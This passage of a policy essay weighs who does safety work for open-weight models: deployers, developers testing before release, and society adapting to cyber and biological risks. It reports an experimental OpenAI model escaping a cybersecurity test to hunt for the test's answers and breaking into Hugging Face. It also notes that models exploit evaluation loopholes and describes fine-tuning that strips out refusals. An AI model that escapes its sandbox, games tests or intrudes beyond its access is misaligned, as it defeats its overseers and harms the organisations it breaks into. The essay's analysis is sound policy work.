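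This concession is significant because only the developer controls the weights before publication. If responsibility follows control, the developer of a dangerous enough model is responsible for what a hostile user later does with it. Someone also has to measure the model's dangerous capabilities before release, or no government could apply Buytaert's test.

Some material is harmful whatever the context. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and say it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They still think it worthwhile for a developer to block all nude images, because this inconveniences legitimate users much less than refusing to write any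 emails would.

That comparison of costs is more useful than the essay's title. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. The essay's exceptions allow for this, so the two sides differ mainly over how many exceptions there are, and the number may be growing. A model asked for one email gets very little information about the plan behind it, but an agent told to find the targets, write to them and log in to their accounts is given most of the plan. Attackers can still hide the plan by splitting it between separate sessions, though this is less convenient.

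### Faults that come with the model

Even a careful deployer can miss a fault that it inherits from the developer. Suppose a model sorts messages well except when a patient mentions one uncommon drug. A test on 2,000 messages might never include that drug. The hospital could correct the fault by fine-tuning if it knew about it, but it has no particular reason to look for it. It can still limit the damage by having a nurse read the low-ranked messages.

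Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, accepts much of the case against judging models in isolation, and cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any one component. But Singhal points out that a model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its data, ranked its answers and drafted its guiding principles. Training merges their judgements into one set of weights. Unless something downstream catches it, a skewed instruction to the raters can therefore affect every deployment at once, which engineers call common-mode failure. For the same reason, a hospital gains little by using a second copy of the same model to check the first.

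Deployers can respond by choosing a better model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, calls the safety of the base model "crucial" and treats choosing one as the first step in building an application. But deployers need good information to choose well. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, and three-quarters of the models had fields on safety. Many of these fields only warned that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or the conditions under which its safeguards failed.

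Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether they trained a model on another model's outputs, so a hospital can't tell where a model's behavior came from or whether two models it is comparing derive from the same earlier model. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, so demand from deployers doesn't seem to be fixing the problem.

A model that evades its restrictions would be a harder case. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an experimental OpenAI model that, Hall reports, had escaped from a cybersecurity test. Nobody had given it permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from a group expecting very rapid AI progress, argues that outside controls suit the early stage, when models are near human level. It compares using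 them against a far more capable adversary to relying on good passwords against a foreign intelligence service. A spy agency has excellent computer security but still checks whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by models as an engineering problem to address "during development and throughout deployment". They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they expect better AI to help detect deception. Some evidence supports their emphasis on the surrounding system. OpenAI, quoted in EHO Musings' *Open vs. Closed Weights* (2026), found that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold under the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. But OpenAI built both the model and that software, and standing instructions only help if training has made the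 model follow them. A hospital that downloads weights has to build its own surrounding system, and it still depends on the developer to train a model that follows the hospital's instructions.

### Where the argument holds

The argument holds for harms that a deployer can detect and has reason to prevent, such as sorting errors at the hospital and most misuse by an integrator's customers. It fails for misuse by someone running a private copy, because that person is the deployer and wants the harm. It holds only partly for hidden faults from training, since a deployer can contain some of their effects without being able to find the faults.

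It is harder to say who will prevent harm that falls mostly on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep many deployers careful, and use self-driving cars as their example. Waymo had the best safety record of the four companies they compare and led the market, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that market forces worked less well for social media. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected users, so social media companies had less to lose by neglecting safety. Narayanan and Kapoor look to regulation where market forces fall short.

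The hospital is somewhere between these cases. A patient who gets worse while waiting for an answer will rarely learn that software ranked their message 28th out of 30. The hospital may never learn this either unless it keeps logs and somebody has a reason to read them. Another Knight Institute essay, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, finds much of Narayanan and Kapoor's critique compelling but argues against leaving the work to developers and deployers alone. It proposes that deployers assess the risks of their own uses, with help from outside experts, but not the risks to society as a whole. A hospital can reasonably check how a model sorts its own inbox but can't judge the effects of a thousand hospitals sorting their messages with the same model.

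## The view that safety work moves back before release

A hospital's permissions, logs and nurse make only its own copy of the model safer. Somebody else can download another copy and run it without any of these safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Some people therefore conclude that only the safety work finished before the weights are published counts. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't reverse a decision to publish.

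Tse and colleagues offer a detailed method for acting on this view. They started from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab for frontier developers in general. For models of intermediate risk, that framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting what passes through the API, and overseeing where and how people deploy the model. All three fail once the weights are public, so Tse and colleagues see the burden of mitigation moving upstream and outward.

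Safety work before release includes choosing the training data, testing what an attacker could do with the model, and deciding how to release it. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. They don't think filtering is enough alone, and they limit it to the narrow group of open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier.

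### Why an open model reaches the threshold sooner

A risk threshold is a level of risk at which a developer has to change its plans, for instance by adding safeguards or postponing a release. Tse and colleagues use four dimensions to judge whether a model has crossed one. The deployment environment is where the model runs, for whom, and under what oversight. The threat source is what could trigger the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a fault in the model. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible, especially any skill an attack requires. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and a model crosses the threshold when that risk exceeds what society can absorb.

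Suppose a model is good at turning software flaws into working attacks. The risk might be acceptable if the developer serves the model through an API and can cut off abusers. If the developer publishes the same weights, some copies will run unmonitored, and the possible attackers will range from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to teams with resources like the developer's own. The same level of skill may therefore be too high in the open model, even if it was tolerable in the served one.

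The developer also has to measure capability differently. It can assess a served model as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want the developer to assess what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. This usually gives a higher figure, which the developer then compares with a stricter limit. Doing both can count the same problem twice, so a developer that has already tested the model without its refusals shouldn't also lower the limit merely because attackers can remove them.

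The method has no formula or numerical limits. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, so two developers could apply it to the same model and reach different answers. Z.ai, a co-author, publishes open weights and so has an interest in the outcome of these judgements. The resilience dimension is also hard to apply to open weights, because Tse and colleagues write that whether a capability crosses the threshold depends on the society that receives it. A developer in Beijing can't limit a public download to countries with good cyber defences, so the model also reaches the societies least able to cope.

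### Green, yellow and red zones

The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model maliciously, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and watch for reports of problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer might open access in stages, admit only vetted researchers, let approved users download the weights, or serve the model through an API while it decides. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit for a danger such as cyber attack or biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release until it re-evaluates the model.

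Openness makes the most difference in the yellow zone. A company that serves its model can keep it in that zone for years, because the controls that make the risk tolerable keep working. If the company publishes the weights, most of those controls disappear. On this reasoning, a developer needs good evidence that a yellow-zone model has become a green-zone one before it publishes the weights. If it later finds that a published model belongs in the red zone, only the rest of society can respond.

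Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that openness makes worse, but promise to add it if evidence emerges that open release increases it. A model could still fail on that ground, because their red lines come from the earlier framework, which has one for loss of control. The omission reasonably reflects the evidence, though it may understate the problem. Even if publishing weights makes a model no more likely to escape human direction, it makes an escape harder to respond to, since nobody can withdraw all the copies.

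Any plan to finish safety work before release also depends on tests that may be unreliable. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that keeps control of its model can respond if it discovers after release that a test was wrong, whereas the developer of an open model relies on the test being right the first time.

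### Testing the worst version someone could make

Developers of open models have often reported how frequently the finished model refuses harmful requests. That rate is a poor guide to misuse because an attacker can change the model before using it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own weights before release, for example by fine-tuning the model, editing parts of the network, or merging it with another model. Tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound on how badly the model could behave than ordinary tests, which only send it questions and read its answers and so give a lower bound.

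Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested what an attacker could do with the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker who has machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers the trainer wants.

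They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. It almost entirely stopped refusing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the leading open models of the time.

In biology, the modified model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's internal tests, and about as well on a set of external ones. It generally outperformed the other open models by small margins. The hacking results barely changed. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which a little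 extra training in hacking doesn't fix.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified gpt-oss was also below that level, and this finding contributed to the decision to publish.

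Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They used fairly simple tools and small sets of training material, and people who download a model can keep improving their methods for years after the developer's test. They may also have overestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because they didn't give those models the same training.

OpenAI's gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous even without safeguards. The first step of the attack removed its refusals, and OpenAI found no clear sign that reducing the biology in its training data had lowered its biology scores. A worst-case test can therefore support publishing a weak model, but it does not make a strong one safe. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High level, and that developers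 would then need new methods. Their comparison is more than a year old, and open models have improved a great deal since.

Most developers don't seem to do anything comparable. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation practices designed mostly for closed models miss risks specific to open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" practices and use them to assess the 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met practices one to four, and most met none. Some developers may have run tests they never described publicly, but if the burden of safety work has moved back before release, most developers have not visibly taken it up.

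Cost is probably part of the reason. OpenAI has some of the best training systems in the world and could afford to imitate a rich attacker. A university or a small company can't, even though its published weights are just as available to such an attacker. Tse and colleagues propose easing this burden by matching the amount of testing to the model's capability. Models well below the closed frontier would need only simplified evaluation, models level with it would need standard tests, and models beyond it would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit.

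### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Its developer delayed releasing the weights, and this is the best-known Chinese case of a developer acting on the view that safety work belongs before release. The details show what such a delay can do and how limited it is.

The model's hacking skill grew out of deliberate training, though Z.ai calls it "emergent". Axios reported that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the model's skill at building attacks then grew beyond what its designers had intended. On ExploitBench, a test of that skill, the model scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor. Z.ai could have influenced this outcome most easily when it chose the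 training tasks, months before the question of delaying the release of the weights came up.

Accounts of the staged release differ. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, that broader access and the API followed, and that the weights came last. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on 14 August, the day of the announcement, that the model was already available to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service. An eWeek report partly reconciles the two accounts, saying that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive attack features for vetted partners. Paying customers could apparently use the model with added safeguards from the first day, but without those features or the weights.

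The weights of *GLM-5.3* came out on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 quoted Z.ai's Li Zixuan on the licence, which allows anyone to run and fine-tune the model and sell products built on it. The licence requires a security review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. Such companies are among the least likely to use it for crime, although they could spread a faulty model very widely.

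A delay like this can give defenders time to prepare, and the developer and its partners may find something that changes the release. Z.ai had already published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, so maintainers had some warning of what to fix. It is less clear that the tests could have changed the decision, since Z.ai named the two-week period in advance and kept to it. A developer that sets its release date before seeing the results will find it harder to act on bad ones, particularly if customers are waiting.

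Two weeks of extra safeguards did not remove the capability that had prompted the delay. In October, *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, featured a report that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

OpenAI and Anthropic have imposed a more lasting restriction on their models most capable of hacking, requiring organisations to register before using them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system between that and full publication, in which how open each model is depends on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its setting, rather than on ideology or precedent. Researchers and public bodies could then use more capable models under suitable conditions, while developers withheld or restricted those that posed a credible threat of misuse.

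Tiers are attractive because they preserve some of the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny. They protect better when approved users work with the model on the developer's machines than when they receive their own copy. If a developer gives the weights to 200 approved laboratories, it has to trust the security of all 200, since a single leak has the same effect as publishing the weights. Tiers are also less useful to governments that want independence from suppliers, since a ministry that has to apply for access still depends on the supplier.

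### Marginal risk and how it adds up

The main objection to this caution is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives, including closed models, other technologies and open models already in circulation.

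The objection is strong for gpt-oss. On most of the biology evaluations, another open model already scored at or near its level, so an attacker who couldn't download gpt-oss could have used that model instead. Stricter release rules can also hurt defenders. Such rules might have left Hugging Face without GLM-5.2 when it investigated its break-in.

However, the size of a marginal risk depends heavily on what one measures. In the benchmark results on Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the model beat the rival open model Kimi K3 by only 4.5 percentage points on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws, but by about 22 points on ExploitBench, which tests how well it exploits them. A developer could call the added risk small only if it left out the ExploitBench result.

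This also makes tests of earlier models less reassuring. In July, the US and UK government AI institutes found that Kimi K3 didn't run code of its choosing, the most severe outcome ExploitBench records, on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. The result was good evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 came out a month later and scored much higher on the same benchmark.

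Comparisons with closed models are harder still. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker might extract from the real o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up a harmful task. That was a sensible upper bound, but the public never had access to that version. A real attacker would have had to get past o3's refusals and might have lost their account. A comparison that overestimates how much the closed model would help an attacker makes the open model seem to add less than it does.

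Even accurate estimates of marginal risk can mislead when developers make them one release at a time. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and most experts would consider 80 unacceptable. Ten developers then each release a model that scores three points higher than the previous best. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the tenth model scores 80. Because each release raises the baseline for the next, a standard based only on marginal risk would not block any of them.

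Although the marginal argument favoured their own release, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open models could otherwise gradually reach High or critical levels without any single large step. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's data, training or tools, instead of relying on earlier results. GLM-5.3's gains in exploitation, for example, came from later training alone.

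The reply about accumulation seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Once someone has published a model that scores 80, the eleventh developer can correctly say that withholding another such model would protect hardly anybody. An absolute limit works only if developers respect it before any of them has passed it.

### When one developer holds back

One cautious developer can't enforce such a limit. Suppose five developers could each publish a model with the same dangerous capability, and each independently has an 80% chance of deciding not to. The chance that all five hold back is only about 33%. The least cautious developer in effect decides for everyone, and may also have the weakest testing.

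Developers that delay releasing weights out of caution lose users in the meantime. Firms and governments that want to hold their own weights will adopt whichever good model they can download, and may stay with its family for years. This loss is greater under a diffusion-first strategy, which rewards developers for being widely used. Z.ai reduced the loss by selling access to GLM-5.3 during the delay. It also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the main model.

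Restraint by the closed laboratories has a similar limit. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI can require registration for its own strongest models, but it cannot stop other developers from releasing similar capabilities openly. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its index of general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used a different measure, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept its model private, people could still have downloaded Ergo, an American model less than six months behind the frontier.

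These figures describe general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill may be wider or narrower. They suggest that one developer's restraint usually delays a capability's spread by weeks or months. A longer delay would require a limit that all the leading developers accepted, and Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

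## The view that society has to absorb the risk

A delay of a few months is only useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. Some people therefore focus on the places where an attack would arrive, rather than on the developer or the deployer. These include a hospital's network, a bank's payment system and a company that makes DNA to order. They argue that once a dangerous capability is widely available, these are the only places left to stop the harm. The hospital has to patch its software because attackers have better tools, even if it has never used AI itself.

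*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement of this view. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the model or how many people have it. Refusal training and staged release don't count as adaptation, because they change what a model will do or who can get it. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

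They want more adaptation mainly because capabilities get cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government that wanted to control a capability would have to supervise ever smaller companies, and eventually perhaps individuals.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why this matters more for some goals than for others. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability that more people can reach every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large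 plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out, they were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI causes harm as a chain of five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is the resulting break-in, and the wider impact might be that a foreign state buys the stolen files and copies a weapon.

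Adaptation can interrupt the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. The table applies these to three threats, using measures that Bernardi and colleagues or Toner suggest.

| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing at an arms manufacturer | Keep staff names and contact details private | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let few people open sensitive files | Plant false documents among the real ones |
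| Attack on a power grid or hospital | Agree with other countries to prosecute attackers | Find and patch flaws, share warnings between operators | Keep backup power, practise restarting the grid, compensate victims |
| Engineered disease | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Monitor for outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment | Produce treatments and vaccines quickly |

These measures work whichever model the attacker used. A bank that holds an unusual payment for checking can stop a scam written with GLM-5.3, with a jailbroken closed model or by hand. They also restrict legitimate use less. A model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students, whereas a DNA company that screens its orders inconveniences only its own customers.

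Adaptation still depends on developers, because people can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. Bernardi and colleagues want developers to test models before deployment, share the results, and release the models in stages so that others have time to act. They present adaptation as a complement to work on the models themselves.

### The time available

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Forecasting a dangerous capability earlier or delaying open releases lengthens the buffer.

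The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured something close to this buffer for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest tasks suited someone technical with little security experience, and the hardest required an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The researchers then found the closed models that had done about as well and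 counted the months between release dates.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning as easily as from a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no defenders. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it didn't try especially hard to get the best out of them.

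Epoch AI's estimate is similar after adjusting for a difference in counting. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. That model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart counted back from October, but Z.ai had published the weights in August. Counted from release to release, as AISI does, the lag is about five months. Some of the index scores rest on only a few tests.

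In July, AISI didn't know whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, but they since have. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, Moonshot's open model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Anthropic's release. This lag is longer than the one Raschka found for the same model's general ability, so rankings of general ability may make the buffer for hacking look shorter than it is.

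Models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. A month later, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5.

Closed models have since broken into harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. If the lag between closed and downloadable models stays the same, a model that can do this will be available to download in the first half of 2027. Organisations with similar networks have until then to improve their security.

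### How quickly defences spread

Five months is plenty of time to install a software update, but publishing the update creates a second, much shorter deadline. An attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it yet. Security specialists call this an N-day exploit.

AI has made it much easier to build attacks from software fixes. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working alone, built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Downloadable models can now do similar work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Lee found that GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each.

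Defenders can use the buffer to find flaws first with the best closed models, but they should also use it to speed up patching. Each fix they publish points attackers to the flaw it repairs, so finding more flaws helps much less if users take weeks to install the fixes. A company that cuts its patching time from a month to two days is safer against attacks that use any later model.

Many organisations are slow to install security fixes even when they have time. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw and disrupted hospitals across England, where many computers still lacked the fix. The hospitals had time to install it, so a longer buffer might not have helped unless somebody had also made patching a priority. By comparison, Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3 lengthened a buffer of about five months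 by roughly a tenth.

Defences that need new rules take far longer. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen. The US government first published guidance on these checks in 2010, but it was voluntary. President Biden's AI executive order of October 2023, whose screening rules Toner cites as a model, made federal research funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More than fourteen years after the first guidance, the US still had no settled national requirement. AISI's lag figures apply only to hacking, so the buffer for biology could be longer than seven months, but it would have to be many times longer to allow for policymaking this slow.

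Bernardi and colleagues expect societies to be slow to respond to harm from AI. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and the link between smoking and disease is simpler than most links between AI and harm. People have to agree on what the problem is, and institutions need the money and skill to respond.

### What happened after GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 was an early test of how well society copes when a strong hacking model becomes public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, revisits a prediction from a few weeks earlier that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. In Lambert's view, GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level as Mythos, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of new harm.

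Critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a wave that some people called "Black October", and more hacks were reported. By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. Lambert now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software.

Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is conclusive. GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, so it was a slightly weaker test than Lambert suggests. Attackers may also need months to learn to use a new tool, and victims may take even longer to notice a break-in. But October's disclosures were of flaws, not attacks, and many may have come from defenders finding problems first. Lambert also points out that an attack takes several steps. In the Firefox case, an attacker would still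 have had to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

### Openness as a help to defenders

Some supporters of open weights also argue that openness improves defence. They most often cite the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face, an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company processed uploaded data. The agent stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

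Staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done. After the commercial models refused to process the log, staff used GLM-5.2 to help reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the analysis did not send any of those credentials outside the company.

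The intruders were closed models that had escaped from a test at OpenAI through a previously unknown software flaw and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) identified them five days later as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both with reduced refusals. Keeping the models' weights private didn't protect Hugging Face, which supports the case for stronger defences whatever happens to open models.

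Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in particular. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access, so a closed model might help next time. But an organisation has to get that approval before an emergency, and many small ones never will. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

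Less than two weeks after the disclosure, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which makes the broader case. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* names more than 100 founding partners, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, and asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Members are also contributing tools. Microsoft has a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and debate whether they are real, and IBM and Red Hat are offering digitally signed patches. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reported that the three companies were absent at the launch.

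NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the argument is sound for tasks like reading logs, where privacy matters and a model a few months behind the best is good enough. It is less convincing for finding new flaws before attackers do, because an open model gives both sides the same skill on the same day, whereas the developer of a closed model can give defenders access first. NVIDIA accepts that defenders need both open and closed models, and that people can misuse open ones, but says closed models carry similar risks, without addressing the fact that a closed model's developer can still cut off an abuser.

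### Unequal countries and harms without a defence

The head start depends on access. AISI describes the buffer as a window for defenders who can use the most capable closed systems, and not everyone can. In June, US export controls briefly kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. An electricity company in a country without access gets a comparable tool only when someone publishes an open one, and local criminals get it at the same time. In the months before then, the company can still patch its systems and train its staff, but it lacks the best tools for finding its own flaws.

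Countries with poor access to closed models have the most to gain from open ones, for defence as well as for ordinary use. But they may also suffer most from the attacks that open models make easier, because they tend to have fewer security specialists and less money for backup systems.

Some harms have no good defence at the point of impact. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open-weight models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and images of child sexual abuse. Police can prosecute the makers and websites can remove the images, but victims can't protect themselves the way software users can by installing a patch. Preventing these harms therefore depends mainly on avoidance, or on training the model so that it can't produce such images.

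Another difficulty with biological weapons is that a single failure could kill a great many people. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that because models can run on local hardware, monitoring how people use them can no longer detect weapons work. Developers' precautions also vary. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. DNA screening and disease monitoring would help whichever model an attacker used, but an outbreak would keep spreading while vaccines were made and distributed.

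Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or that several new threats may arrive together. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner still thinks that making the most of whatever time there is would be better than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

Toner also excludes loss of control from the argument, because people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual form of it, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for important decisions and removing AI systems that make harmful ones. But they also suggest investing in ways to make AI systems act as people wish, even where people can't supervise them properly. This is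 alignment research, and for most models the developer would have to apply it during training.

Somebody also has to pay for adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues call on governments, philanthropists and companies to fund it, and cite an estimate that climate adaptation receives 27% of the world's climate finance. A developer that publishes a model with strong hacking abilities pays little of the cost of the patching that the model makes urgent. People working from Z.ai's list of flaws still had to write, check and distribute each fix, and many open-source maintainers are unpaid.

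## The view that the work lapses, and what integrators do in practice

The fourth answer is that some safety work goes undone, as when an unpaid maintainer never gets round to writing a fix. People who give this answer can agree that deployers are often best placed to check a system, but they doubt that most deployers will. When a developer publishes weights, work that one company with a safety team could have done may fall to thousands of integrators, many of whom lack the skill, money, information or incentive to do it.

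*Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, calls this a "governance inversion". Accountability spreads across "thousands of home networks and server closets", while the people running those machines all depend on a few model families from a small number of labs.

### Why a firm might skip the work

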